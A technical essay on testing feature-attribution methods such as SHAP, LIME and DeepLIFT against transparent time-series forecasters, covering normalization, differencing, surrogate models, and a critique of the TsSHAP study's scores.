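skforecast's *Forecaster explainability*, a tutorial for an older version of that Python library, shows how easily a user can stop at the one-step model. It passes the forecaster's internal regression model and its training table to TreeSHAP. Every row of that table contains seven real daily values and the next day's temperature, and the target is the next day's electricity demand. The resulting attributions explain one-day-ahead predictions, even if the user wants to know about a forecast for next week.

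A seasonal-naive forecaster reveals this, because the one-step model's forecast is attributed entirely to lag 4 at every horizon. A program that counts lags back from the date being forecast would also report lag 4, correctly, at horizons 1 to 4. At horizon 5 it would report lag 8, while the untraced explanation would still give lag 4.

Jullum and colleagues avoid the problem by treating an autoregressive forecaster as one function that turns the last few observations into all the forecasts. Their temperature example could therefore show the contributions shrinking as the horizon grew. Explaining only the one-step model could not show this.

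### When the program subtracts the window's mean

Some programs subtract each window's mean before the model sees the data and add it back to the forecast afterwards. The naive forecast is still 120. But an explainer that examines the output before the program adds the mean back is explaining a different quantity:

centred forecast = x₁ − (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + x₆) ÷ 6

Subtracting the window's mean from the last observation gives that observation a weight of 1 − 1/6, or 0.833, because it is also one of the six values in the mean. Each of the other five has a weight of −0.167. With a reference value of 100, the correct contributions of lags 1 to 6 are 16.67, −1.67, −1.17, −0.17, −0.67 and 0.33, which add up to the full difference of 13.33.

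A longer window makes the pattern harder to see but no smaller overall. With 24 lags, each unused lag has a weight of only −0.042, but together they still account for half of the total absolute sensitivity.

Adding the mean back restores the expected answer because it adds 1/6 to every weight. Calculating the mean once and keeping it fixed while the explainer alters the inputs also restores the expected answer. The tester therefore needs to know which output the explainer examines and whether the program recalculates the mean for every altered window.

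Dividing by the window's standard deviation as well gives a standardized forecast of 1.88, with sensitivities of 0.035 to lag 1, −0.044 to lag 2 and 0.030 to lag 6. A gradient method would rank lag 2 above the only lag that the naive forecaster uses, and that ranking would be correct for the standardized output.

Subtracting a fixed number, such as the mean of the training data, doesn't have these effects. *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2024) points out that Integrated Gradients gives the same attributions when the inputs are shifted and rescaled by fixed amounts. In its house price example, the normalized inputs look quite different from the originals, but the attributions are identical. This holds only if the reference values are transformed in the same way, because a zero in the new units stands for a different original value.

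Normalization can also change what a model learns in training, and its attributions with it. A naive forecaster with frozen weights rules that out.

An error is easier to trace when it comes from scaling the output by a fixed amount. If an explainer gives 1.88 for the naive forecaster's lag 1 and the correct value is 13.33, dividing 13.33 by 1.88 gives roughly the standard deviation, 7.11. Nixtla says the relative sizes of its attributions remain valid under such scaling. A tester can confirm this with the moving-average forecaster, whose three attributions should all be wrong by the same factor.

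### When the inputs are differences

Other programs replace the series with its first value and the changes from one observation to the next. The example series becomes 98, 6, −3, 6, 3 and 10, and the naive forecast is their sum:

98 + 6 − 3 + 6 + 3 + 10 = 120

Every input now has a weight of 1. If the first value has a reference of 100 and each change has a reference of zero, the contributions are −2, 6, −3, 6, 3 and 10. They still add up to 20, but the latest change contributes only half of it. An explainer that spreads the credit across all six inputs is correct. A key that gives all 20 to one input is correct only for the original observations.

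The sensitivities to changes can be converted back to sensitivities to observations. Increasing an observation raises the change that ends with it and lowers the change that starts from it, so its sensitivity is the ending change's sensitivity minus the starting change's. For a middle observation, that is 1 − 1, or zero. The last observation has no later change to subtract, so its sensitivity is 1. The first observation's sensitivity is also zero, because its own weight of 1 is reduced by the first change's weight of 1. Multiplying each observation's sensitivity by its distance from its reference value gives the original answer key.

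TH Köln's *forecaster.recursive._forecaster_recursive.ForecasterRecursive* lists differencing and a transformation of the target among the forecaster's options, so the model inside may receive inputs the user never sees. If a tester puts a last-value rule inside such a program with differencing switched on, the rule will repeat the last change and forecast 130.

To forecast 120, the inner model has to predict a change of zero. An explainer applied to that inner model should return zero for every input, because the model's output never changes.

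### Noise, penalties and bins

Sampling noise varies between runs and shrinks as the explainer takes more samples. Zhao and colleagues prove that for their method, which goes through each random order forwards and then backwards, the typical error is σ ÷ √m. Here m is the number of pairs of orders, and σ measures how much the result varies between pairs. Quadrupling the number of pairs therefore halves the error.

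They also show that σ depends only on interactions among three or more inputs, and a naive forecaster has none. If the results for a naive forecaster vary with the seed, the tester should look for another source of randomness, such as a random background sample.

Many versions of LIME penalize large coefficients when they fit their linear model, which causes a different kind of error. *S-LIME* (2021) says the default is often lasso, which penalizes the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. Garreau and von Luxburg's *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) describes a default version that uses ridge regression, which penalizes the sum of their squared values. The tester has to check which penalty the software uses.

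Suppose the altered lags are independent with variance 1, and the program minimizes the average squared error plus λ times the penalty. With unlimited samples, ridge divides every weight by 1 + λ. Lasso moves every weight towards zero by λ/2 and stops at zero.

With λ = 0.4, lasso reduces the naive forecaster's weight from 1 to 0.8. It also changes the drift forecaster's one-step weights from 1.2 and −0.2 to 1 and 0, which are the correct weights for a naive forecaster. More samples would make these estimates more precise but would not correct the error.

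A ridge penalty can even give credit to an unused lag. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) derives the coefficients that a version of LIME with a ridge penalty would return with unlimited samples:

coefficients = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ × cov(inputs, output)

Σ is the covariance matrix of the altered inputs, and I is the identity matrix. For a naive forecaster with two lags that each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the coefficients without a penalty are 1 and 0. With λ = 1, they are 0.37 and 0.28, because sharing the weight between two similar inputs reduces the sum of the squared coefficients.

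More samples can reduce this bias in programs that add up the squared errors instead of averaging them, because a fixed penalty then matters less as the number of samples grows. Garreau and von Luxburg found that LIME's default ridge penalty of 1 made almost no difference with 5,000 samples, while a penalty of 1,000 visibly shrank the coefficients. Setting the penalty to zero is therefore a more direct test than adding samples.

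LIME's default for tabular data has another feature that affects the answer key. It divides each input's range into four bins and records only whether an altered value falls in the same bin as the original. For a weighted sum without a penalty, Garreau and von Luxburg prove that the coefficient approaches:

weight × (mean of the value's own bin − average of the other bins' means)

Suppose past values of lag 1 are spread evenly between 80 and 120, so the bin means are 85, 95, 105 and 115. For the naive forecaster, LIME returns 115 − 95, or 20, whether the last observation is 111 or 118. This matches neither the contributions, which would be 11 and 18 with a reference value of 100, nor the sensitivity, which would be 1 in both cases.

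With five bins, a last observation of 103 falls in the middle bin. That bin's mean and the average of the others are both 100, so lag 1 gets a coefficient of zero even though it determines the whole forecast. Garreau and von Luxburg produced the same effect with a ten-input linear model, where changing from four bins to five pushed all the coefficients close to zero. They don't consider this a good property, which seems right.

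Unused inputs get zero apart from sampling noise, so noise doesn't explain consistent credit on an unused lag. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) proves that LIME's coefficients approach the linear model's true weights as the number of samples grows, provided that binning is off and idealized assumptions hold, including independent inputs. Turning binning off should therefore bring LIME's coefficients close to the forecaster's sensitivities.

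### Grouped lags and averaged horizons

An explainer that treats several lags as one unit can't show which of them mattered. If it groups lags 1 to 3, the correct group contribution for the naive forecaster is 20. Some plots divide a group's total evenly among its members, so they would show 6.67 for each lag even though the explainer calculated only the total.

Zhao and colleagues demonstrated this limit with an artificial dataset. The target depended on one input at three neighbouring time steps centred on step 9 and on another input at three steps centred on step 17. Methods that grouped whole inputs or whole stretches of time could not locate both. A method that grouped inputs and time segments together put the centres at 13.0 and 11.5, in the wrong order. Their own method, which treats every time step of every input separately, put them at 9.4 and 16.4. The model being explained was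 a trained network, so the remaining errors could come from the network or the explanation method.

A simple test is to give lag 1 its own group, which should then receive the full 20. In one example, Jullum and colleagues report a single contribution of −8.90 degrees for the past temperatures. That number can't be divided between lags afterwards, so the explainer has to run again with separate lags.

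Averaging over horizons also loses information, as the earlier seasonal-naive example showed. Some software does this automatically. The explainer in Twiga, another forecasting tool, returns values averaged over the horizon steps, according to its *Feature Attribution (SHAP)* documentation.

### A correct answer to another question

Raising the naive forecaster's last observation from 120 to 140 shows what an explainer measures. If lag 1's attribution stays at 1, the explainer measures sensitivity. If the attribution rises from 20 to 40, the explainer measures contribution relative to a reference value of 100. If the attribution rises from 120 to 140, the reference value is zero, as in gradient times input. For any contribution method with a fixed reference, the reference value is the last observation minus lag 1's attribution.

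*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* shows how much the verdict on a method depends on the score used. In its simulations, plain gradients matched the contributions of numerical inputs to a prediction poorly, with correlations that varied widely around zero. Yet for linear effects, the same gradients separated used from unused inputs almost perfectly. The paper also argues that gradients are unsuitable as the reference answer for methods that divide the output among the inputs. A tester who expects a gradient method to report contributions would fail it on signed error but pass it on the share it gives to unused lags.

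A tool's name may not make clear what it measures. Nixtla's *Understanding forecasts* describes three kinds of explanation for the company's TimeGPT model. The first breaks a forecast into contributions. The second is meant to show what the forecast is "sensitive to". It replaces an input with its typical historical value and measures how much the forecast changes. If the typical value is 100, the naive forecaster's forecast changes by 20. By the definitions used here, that is the input's contribution, and its sensitivity would be 1. The third ranks inputs by how useful they have been for predicting the target over time. This ranking describes the data, so it need not match the logic of any one forecaster.

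A method that explains forecast errors, such as Zhao and colleagues', can reverse the signs in its explanation when the outcome changes. An explanation of the forecast can't depend on the outcome, so changing only the outcome shows whether a wrong answer arose because the method explained the error instead of the forecast.

### When the answer key is wrong

The tester should also test the key separately, without any explainer, by raising one lag by 1, rerunning the forecaster and recording the change in the forecast. For a weighted sum, that change is the lag's weight, and raising the lag by 10 should change the forecast by ten times as much. If it doesn't, the program may be re-estimating something, such as a smoothing weight, each time the data change.

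Published formulas need this test too. Villani and colleagues' proposition about the MA(q) process makes a doubtful substitution for past shocks, and its signs for the middle lags are the opposite of those in its proof. With two past shocks and coefficients of 0.5 and 0.2, the proposition gives lag 2 a weight of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, while the proof gives it 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so no explainer could match both. Raising lag 2 by 1 in the proof's equation lowers the forecast by 0.3, so the sign in the proposition is wrong even if we accept the substitution.

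### An order for ruling causes out

Testers should check the answer key first, because every other comparison depends on it. They should blame a software error only after ruling out other causes, since many correct methods look broken when testers expect a different result.

1. Raise each lag in turn and rerun the forecaster at every horizon in the test, using the same function that the explainer calls. If the changes don't match the key, correct the key or the forecaster.
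2. Add the attributions to the base and identify the total. On the example series, 120 is the forecast, 13.33 is the centred forecast and 1.88 is the standardized one.
3. Turn off any grouping or averaging, then run the seasonal-naive forecaster at horizons 1 to 5 to check the labels and the recursion.
4. Raise the last observation to find out whether the explainer reports sensitivity or contribution, and with what reference value.
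5. Repeat the run on a series of independent values to see whether conditional filling-in explains the credit on unused lags.
6. Increase the number of samples, then remove penalties and bins.
7. Work out by hand what the method's own definition gives for a naive forecaster with two lags. If the software returns something else, it has an error. If it returns the same numbers, the method answers another question.

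In the brewery example, the explainer gave +7 to lag 1 and +3 to lag 4, with a fixed reference value of 40 for every lag. Changing lag 4 doesn't change the naive forecast, so the answer key is right. The attributions add up to the correct total of 10, so the output and the units are probably right. A wrong label would have moved all 10 to another lag instead of splitting it. The fixed reference value rules out conditional filling-in. Too few samples can't be the cause in Shapley sampling, because a single ordering gives exact attributions for a weighted sum.

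If the explainer works through a surrogate, as Raykar and colleagues' method does, the next test is to change lag 4 alone and rerun the surrogate. If the surrogate's forecast changes, the surrogate uses a lag that the original ignores, and the +3 may be a correct explanation of the surrogate, which is an imperfect copy of the original. If the forecast never changes, whatever the values of the other lags, the +3 is an error in the explainer.

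## A published check: TsSHAP on six forecasters

TsSHAP explains a forecaster through a surrogate, so it can go wrong in the way just described. Raykar and colleagues at IBM Research introduced it in a 2023 study and ran it on six forecasters, including the naive, seasonal-naive and moving-average ones. They chose some of the six because their logic is easy to read, so the explanations can be checked against it. Their tables also allow a closer check of the naive forecaster than they made.

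### How TsSHAP builds an explanation

As outlined earlier, TsSHAP trains a tree surrogate to imitate the forecasts that the original forecaster would have made at past dates. To collect these forecasts, a step known as backtesting, it refits classical forecasters such as exponential smoothing at every date, while a machine learning model usually needs training only once. Raykar's online guide, *TimeSHAP*, calls backtesting one of the most expensive steps, because the number of fits grows with the length of the series. (The guide uses a different name for the method, which an unrelated explainer also has.)

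The surrogate takes seven families of features as input: lags, seasonal lags, statistics of a recent window, statistics of the whole history so far, calendar dates, holidays, and trend terms such as the time step and its square. Users can also define their own features.

The surrogate is an XGBoost model, which builds decision trees in sequence so that each one corrects the errors left by the earlier ones. For the naive forecaster on the example series (98, 104, 101, 107, 110, 120), with five of the possible features, it would work from this table:

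| Observation | Lag 1 | Lag 2 | Lag 3 | Mean of last 3 | Maximum of last 3 | Forecast to imitate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4th | 101 | 104 | 98 | 101 | 104 | 101 |
| 5th | 107 | 101 | 104 | 104 | 107 | 107 |
| 6th | 110 | 107 | 101 | 106 | 110 | 110 |
| 7th (future) | 120 | 110 | 107 | 112.33 | 120 | 120 |

The surrogate trains on the first three rows and then forecasts the seventh observation. The last column always equals lag 1, so this forecaster is among the easiest to imitate.

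The surrogate forecasts only one step ahead, so for later steps TsSHAP feeds the surrogate's earlier forecasts back in as lags. A local explanation covers one forecast, a semi-local one covers a stretch of the horizon, and a global one gives each feature's average absolute attribution over the whole dataset.

### How closely the surrogate copied each forecaster

Raykar and colleagues used five series: two of jeans sales from a fashion retailer (158 weeks and 1,095 days), 872 months of US unemployment rates, 2,905 days of views of Peyton Manning's Wikipedia page, and 731 days of bike rentals. The forecast horizon was 10% of each series' length. Besides the three simple forecasters already mentioned, they tested simple exponential smoothing with a weight of 0.5, an XGBoost forecaster, and Prophet, which adds up a trend, seasonal patterns and holiday effects.

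The table shows the surrogate's error as a MASE. This error is the gap between the surrogate's forecasts and the original forecaster's, so it does not depend on whether either was accurate.

| Forecaster | Weekly jeans | Daily jeans | Unemployment | Page views | Bike rentals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Seasonal-naive | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
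| Moving-average, k = 6 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Simple exponential smoothing, weight 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Prophet | 1.07 | 0.87 | 5.88 | 1.50 | 1.01 |
| XGBoost | 0.91 | 0.86 | 6.04 | 3.11 | 1.36 |

The surrogate matched the naive forecaster closely on every series but matched the two complex forecasters poorly on most. On unemployment, its forecasts differed from Prophet's by 0.95 percentage points on average. The MASE was 5.88, meaning this error was 5.88 times the typical month-to-month change in the rate, which works out to about 0.16 points. An attribution for that surrogate therefore explains a forecast noticeably different from Prophet's.

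Raykar and colleagues suggest that complex forecasters are harder to imitate. This is plausible, but the surrogate also did badly on the XGBoost forecaster, even though both are the same kind of model. The long horizons may have contributed. On unemployment, the surrogate had to forecast about 87 months ahead from its own earlier forecasts, and the *TimeSHAP* guide warns that errors build up in this procedure.

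Feeding forecasts back in could also explain the surprisingly large errors for the moving average. Suppose the forecaster repeats the mean of the last six values at every horizon, and the surrogate has learned this rule perfectly for one step ahead. On the example series, both predict 106.67 for the first step. For the second step, the surrogate drops the oldest value, 98, and adds its own forecast, which gives 108.11. The surrogate's forecasts settle at 109.86, while the forecaster's stay at 106.67. One-step naive errors on this series average 5.6, so the gap of 3.19 is a MASE of 0.57, within the reported range of 0.16 to 0.78.

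The same procedure adds no error to a perfect copy of the naive, seasonal-naive or exponential smoothing forecaster, because feeding the copy's forecasts back in leaves its later forecasts unchanged. The errors of 0.35 to 0.85 for exponential smoothing must therefore have another source. They may arise because the surrogate approximates a weighted sum of many lags with trees, whose output changes in steps.

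### What the finding of correctness rests on

Raykar and colleagues conclude that the explanations of the four simple forecasters "were found to be correct", meaning they followed each forecaster's strategy. This conclusion is based mainly on looking at which features ranked highest.

For the seasonal-naive forecaster on weekly jeans sales, the value from 52 weeks earlier was the top feature in all three kinds of explanation, and the partial-dependence plot showed a linear relationship. TsSHAP counts lags back from the date being forecast, so lag 52 is the right answer at each of the roughly 16 steps ahead. If lags were counted from the last observation instead, a semi-local explanation would blur the seasonal pattern.

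For the moving average, the top feature was the mean of the past six values. For the naive forecaster, Raykar and colleagues report that the last observation was the most important feature in all three kinds of explanation, but they left out the figure to save space. The paper has no figure for exponential smoothing either, although the online guide has example plots for both forecasters.

This shows only that TsSHAP passes on the top-lag hit rate, because the paper doesn't compare any attribution with a number worked out in advance.

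### Checking the entropy scores against the known answer

One of the paper's three scores makes such a comparison possible. Raykar and colleagues call it complexity, and it is the entropy of the attribution:

entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ)

Here pᵢ is feature i's share of the total attribution. The entropy is 0 if one feature has all the attribution and ln n if n features share it equally. The score comes from *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020), which takes absolute values before computing the shares. The formula in the TsSHAP paper omits that step, but a negative share has no logarithm, so the comparison below assumes absolute values. The TsSHAP paper reports the scores but not the expected values, which follow from each forecaster's formula.

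| Forecaster | Entropy of the correct attribution | Reported for global explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0 | 0.04 to 0.09 |
| Seasonal-naive | 0 | 0.02 to 0.28 |
| Moving-average, k = 6 | 0 if the six-value mean gets all the credit, 1.79 if six lags share it equally | 0.08 to 0.24 |
| Simple exponential smoothing, weight 0.5 | 1.386 if the shares equal the weights | 1.34 to 1.57 |

For the naive forecaster, an entropy of 0.08 means that about 1.5% of the credit leaked to other features if only one of them received it, or about 0.9% if 20 shared it equally. The reported entropies of 0.04 to 0.09 therefore correspond to leaks of at most about 0.7% to 1.8%, depending on the series. The highest entropy for local explanations is 0.13, which corresponds to a leak of about 3%.

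Entropy doesn't depend on which feature receives the attribution, so an explainer that gave 98.5% to lag 4 would also score 0.08. But Raykar and colleagues report separately that the last observation, lag 1, ranked first. Together, these results are good evidence that TsSHAP gave nearly all the attribution to the right input. They don't show whether the amount was right, because lag 1 can have the same share whether its attribution is 20 or 2.

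The highest seasonal-naive score was 0.28, on weekly jeans sales, which corresponds to a leak of about 8% if the whole leak went to one feature. The surrogate may have had too little data to learn from, since only 106 of the 158 weeks have a value from a year earlier.

The moving-average scores are much closer to 0 than to 1.79, which fits the finding that the surrogate relied on the six-value mean. Giving all the credit to that mean and giving equal weight to each of the six lags are both correct, so the answer key depends on the list of features. A tester who wants an explanation in terms of lags should remove the summary features first.

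For exponential smoothing with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, a correct explanation would have an entropy of 2 ln 2, or 1.386, if every lag is a separate feature and all lags are equally far from their reference values on average. The reported scores of 1.34 to 1.57 are close to this, so they are compatible with a correct explanation. They don't confirm one, because four features with 25% each would have an entropy of ln 4, which equals 2 ln 2. The paper's example list of features also includes only three recent lags, which carry 7/8 of the weight, so credit for older values would have to go to other features, such as a rolling mean.

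### Why correct explanations scored badly on faithfulness

Although the explanations were found to be correct, the naive forecaster's global explanations scored only 0.05 to 0.26 on faithfulness, where 1 is best. These low scores are mostly due to how the faithfulness score works.

To compute faithfulness, Raykar and colleagues make altered copies of the series. They separate a smooth trend from the remaining fluctuations, draw blocks of those fluctuations at random, and add them back to the trend. Faithfulness is the correlation between the change in the forecast and the change in the sum of all the attributions.

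Like the sum check, this score can't detect credit given to the wrong feature, because TreeSHAP's attributions always add up to the surrogate's output minus the base. Suppose an altered copy of the example series ends in 114 instead of 120, with the base at 100. The naive forecast falls by 6. In a correct explanation, the attribution for lag 1 falls from 20 to 14, so the sum also falls by 6. An explainer that gave all the credit to lag 4 would produce the same two sums and get the same score.

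The original version by Bhatt and colleagues does not have this defect. It sets a few features at a time to their reference values and correlates the change in the output with the sum of the attributions for those features only. With one lag replaced at a time, the correct explanation of the naive forecast scores 1, while an explanation that gives all the credit to lag 4 scores −0.2. This version is still lenient, since the explainer in the brewery example, which gave +7 to lag 1 and +3 to lag 4, would score 0.91.

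Another problem is that global explanations use absolute values, which no longer add up to the surrogate's output. For the naive forecaster, the correct global attribution of lag 1 is its average distance from the base. If every value in the series rises by 10, the forecast and the base both rise by 10, so the average distance stays the same. A correct global explanation can therefore have almost no correlation with the forecast.

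The naive forecaster's local explanations scored higher, from 0.27 to 0.87. But a surrogate that copied the forecaster this closely should have scored near 1 if the base value had stayed fixed. Perhaps the base value changed between copies, or the code differs from the printed formula, but it isn't clear which from the published numbers.

Raykar and colleagues note that explanations of complex forecasters sometimes score better than explanations of simple ones. On daily jeans sales, the global explanation scored 0.36 for Prophet and 0.24 for the naive forecaster, even though the surrogate copied Prophet much less closely than the naive one. Prophet's explanation cannot be verified and the naive forecaster's is nearly right, so the score is a poor guide to correctness.

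The third score, which the paper calls sensitivity, measures how much the explanation, rather than the forecast, changes when the series changes slightly. Lower scores are supposed to be better. Bhatt and colleagues compare only inputs that have the same output, so a good explanation should barely change. But the altered series in the TsSHAP study change the forecast, and a correct explanation has to change with it, as when the attribution for lag 1 falls from 20 to 14. An explainer that returned the same numbers for every series would get a perfect score of zero.

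This score may reflect the forecaster more than the explainer. If the six latest values change independently, their mean typically changes 0.41 times as much as a single value. The moving average's local scores were 0.39 times the naive forecaster's on weekly jeans sales and 0.44 times on bike rentals, but the ratio was 0.94 on daily jeans sales and above 1 on unemployment.

### What a tree surrogate can get wrong

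A decision tree forecasts the average of the training examples that end up in the same leaf, so it can't forecast beyond the range it was trained on. *Automated univariate time series forecasting with regression trees* (Martínez and Frías, 2026) gives the example of a tree that uses lag 1 to forecast a rising series and predicts 18 for all eight steps ahead.

Martínez and Frías also tested single trees on 23,000 yearly series from the M4 forecasting competition. In about 76% of these series, the future values went outside the historical range. Subtracting the mean of the lags from the inputs and the target lowered the trees' average MASE from 7.90 to 3.39.

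They did not test boosted trees such as XGBoost, but those normally add up fixed leaf values too, so their output stops changing once an input passes the last split. *Adaptive Alarm Threshold Prediction in 4G Mobile Networks* (2026) reports R² values of −12.46 and −113.44 for XGBoost on two targets, far worse than always forecasting the mean. It attributes these to an input that reached 15.3 in the test data but never exceeded 7.5 in training.

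This limit affects the naive forecaster whenever the last observation is a record high. The highest forecast in the training table above is 110, so the surrogate will return about 110 for the seventh observation, where the naive forecast is 120. With the average training target of 106 as the base, lag 1 should contribute 14, but TreeSHAP can give it only about 4. Raising the last observation from 120 to 130 doesn't change the surrogate's output, so lag 1 would appear to have no effect at this level. TsSHAP would still pass a check of the top feature, because lag 1 would rank first.

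Subtracting the mean of the lags, as Martínez and Frías did, largely avoids the limit. But TreeSHAP would then explain the centred forecast, which has a different answer key.

A low average error doesn't rule out a large error on the forecast being explained. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) found that a surrogate's average agreement with its target depended on the inputs used to measure it, and recommended also checking agreement at the input being explained. For TsSHAP, this means comparing the surrogate's forecast with the original forecaster's before reading the attribution.

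Even a surrogate with almost no error can use the wrong input. Martínez and Frías describe a quarterly series whose values each year are always close to 10, 20, 5 and 15, in that order. A tree that uses only lag 1 can forecast this series very well, because each value indicates the next. For example, a value near 5 is always followed by one near 15. The tree's forecasts would also closely match those of a seasonal-naive forecaster. TreeSHAP would correctly attribute the tree's forecasts to lag 1, but the seasonal-naive forecaster uses lag 4. TsSHAP's seasonal lags make this mismatch less likely, provided the user sets the right season length.

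Overlapping features cause a similar problem. In the training table, the maximum of the last three values equals lag 1 in two of the three rows. In a series that always rises, the two are equal in every row, so the surrogate could use either feature or both with the same error. To find out which it uses, a tester can try a window in which the last value is not the highest, such as 98, 120 and 110. The naive forecast is 110, and a surrogate that relies on the maximum would return something closer to 120.

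Zhao and Ma (2025), in *Faithful and Interpretable Explanations for Complex Ensemble Time Series Forecasts*, gave their own tree surrogate few lags "to avoid diluting SHAP explanations". This makes the output easier to read, but the explanation can't attribute any of the forecast to a lag the surrogate wasn't given. A check with a seasonal-naive forecaster would therefore fail if the seasonal lag were left out.

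*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) found a related problem in 24 classification datasets. When models made the same predictions, 35.4% of comparisons between them had SHAP rank correlations below 0.5, and tree models agreed less with linear models than with each other. Two classifiers can predict the same class from quite different scores, so part of this disagreement is unsurprising. The paper also gives a proof that the gap between model types disappears when the underlying relationship has no interactions. The naive rule has no interactions, but that doesn't help a surrogate choose between two features that are identical in the training data.

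TreeSHAP can add another error, depending on how it handles absent features. The interventional version computes marginal values, while the path-dependent version follows the tree's branches and weights them by how many training examples went down each one. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) describes two trees that compute the same function but get different feature rankings from the path-dependent version.

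This can happen with a rough copy of the naive forecaster. Suppose lags 1 and 2 are each high half the time and match 90% of the time. The forecast is 110 when lag 1 is high and 90 when it is low, so the average is 100. One tree splits only on lag 1. Another splits on lag 2, then on lag 1 in both branches, and always makes the same forecasts. When both lags are high, the contributions are:

| Tree | Path-dependent: lag 1, lag 2 | Interventional: lag 1, lag 2 |
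|---|---|---|
| Splits on lag 1 only | 10, 0 | 10, 0 |
| Splits on lag 2, then lag 1 | 6, 4 | 10, 0 |

The 4 for lag 2 comes from the branch where lag 2 is high. In 90% of the training examples there, lag 1 is high too, so the branch averages 108 instead of 100. XGBoost would rarely choose the needless split on lag 2 if lag 1 were available, but TsSHAP gives it many correlated features to choose from.

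The example also helps explain why descriptions of the path-dependent version conflict. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026) says it reflects the conditional distribution as represented inside the trees, while *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) says it implicitly treats the splitting variables as independent of the others. The tree that splits only on lag 1 gives the marginal answer, as if the lags were independent, and the tree with the extra split gives the conditional answer. Sarpong and Commey write that the two versions of TreeSHAP differ whenever features are correlated, but both versions give the same answer on the tree with one split.

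SHAP now defaults to the interventional version if the user supplies background data and to the path-dependent one otherwise. Raykar and colleagues define their attributions in interventional terms, so anyone repeating their test on the naive forecaster should supply background data.

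## What tests on other transparent models have found

Outside forecasting, researchers have run explainers on classifiers, regressions and small neural networks whose logic they knew. Dembinsky and colleagues call this a "white box model check". They sort published ways of evaluating explanations into 41 groups, and list 12 publications for this one. The largest group, with 119 publications, takes its ground truth from annotated or synthetic data, as Hertel and colleagues did with their artificial electricity loads. These counts cover publications that proposed a version of a test, so they don't show how often people use it.

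The review classifies the white box check as a test of fidelity, meaning whether an explanation reflects the model's real reasoning. Tests that use annotated data often measure only plausibility, or whether the explanation matches what people expect. But the white box check requires a special model, so it assesses the explanation method rather than the particular explanation a user wants to rely on.

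### Networks with weights set by hand

For XAI-Units, Lee and colleagues built small networks that each carry out one kind of logic. Most networks had ten inputs, with a reference value of zero. They ran explainers from Captum, a library of explanation methods for PyTorch networks, on 1,000 test rows and repeated each test with five random versions of the network. The explainers included DeepLIFT, which passes credit backwards through a network's layers by comparing each neuron's activity with its activity at the reference values.

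The table gives the mean squared error of the attributions on three of the networks. The first computes a plain weighted sum. In the second, each ordinary input has a switch that can cancel its effect. In the third, a category that is either 0 or 1 determines an input's weight.

| Method | Weighted sum | Conflicting inputs | Interacting inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 |
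| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 |
| LIME, no penalty | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 |
| LIME, lasso penalty | 0.005 | 0.092 | 0.090 |

On the weighted sum, only LIME with a lasso penalty made a measurable error. Its mean squared error of 0.005 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.07 per input. LIME without the penalty had no measurable error on the same networks, so the penalty caused the error.

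The other two columns are harder to interpret, because part of the error comes from the answer key. Suppose an input adds 10 to the output and its switch cancels that, so the output is 0. The key is based on removing the switch first, which raises the output to 10, and then the input, which lowers it back to 0. The switch therefore gets −10 and the input +10. Shapley values average over both orders. Removing the input first leaves the output at 0 in both steps, so the averages are −5 for the switch and +5 for the input. An explainer that computed Shapley values exactly would therefore give both effects at half the size listed in the key.

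For interacting inputs, the key uses the opposite order, setting the category before the input. Suppose an input of 10 has a weight of 1 in category 0 and 3 in category 1, and the category is 1. The key credits all 30 to the input and nothing to the category. The Shapley values are 20 and 10, because they average over both orders and setting the category second raises the output from 10 to 30. The errors of 0.055 and 0.073 for Shapley sampling therefore come at least partly from a difference in convention.

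KernelSHAP estimates the same Shapley values, so convention can't explain why its error on conflicting inputs was more than eight times as large. Lee and colleagues suggest that methods based on a linear surrogate struggle with non-linear models, but non-linearity alone doesn't make KernelSHAP inexact. Its regression also used only a sample of the more than one million subsets of this network's 20 inputs. A small sample is enough for a weighted sum because the regression fits the outputs perfectly.

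The three gradient-based methods have a more serious weakness on conflicting inputs. In the hand-built network, a conflict pushes the gradients in the hidden layer to zero, so the input and its switch get no credit. A reader would conclude that neither mattered, although turning off the switch would change the output by 10.

Another network tests whether explanation methods give credit to an input whose value of zero is informative, such as a heart rate of zero, which means that the heart has stopped. Lee and colleagues say a good method should give such an input some credit. But their answer key measures how much the output changes when the input is set to zero, so an input that is already zero gets no credit. Likewise, the naive forecaster's last observation gets no credit when it equals the reference value.

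Lee and colleagues also trained ordinary networks to imitate the hand-built ones. On the weighted sum, every explanation method had a small error when applied to the trained networks, from 0.001 to 0.006. The networks' outputs were also slightly wrong, with a mean squared error of 0.006, so it is unclear how much of the attribution error comes from the explanation methods. This ambiguity is known as the blame problem, and setting the weights by hand avoids it.

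### How a test found an error in DeepLIFT

One XAI-Units network exposed what Lee and colleagues call a normalisation bug in Captum. The network is a classifier that computes a score for each class, called a logit, as a weighted sum of the inputs, then converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function.

Some inputs add the same amount to every logit. Suppose the logits for three classes are 1, 0 and −1, which softmax turns into probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. If one of these common inputs adds 2 to each logit, they become 3, 2 and 1, but the probabilities stay the same because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A correct explanation of the probabilities therefore gives common inputs zero attribution. The test's score, the mask error, is the average squared attribution on these inputs.

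DeepLIFT had an average mask error of 62.9 across the five networks, while every other method in the comparison had an error of zero. The standard deviation was 80.5, so the size of DeepLIFT's error depended heavily on the random weights.

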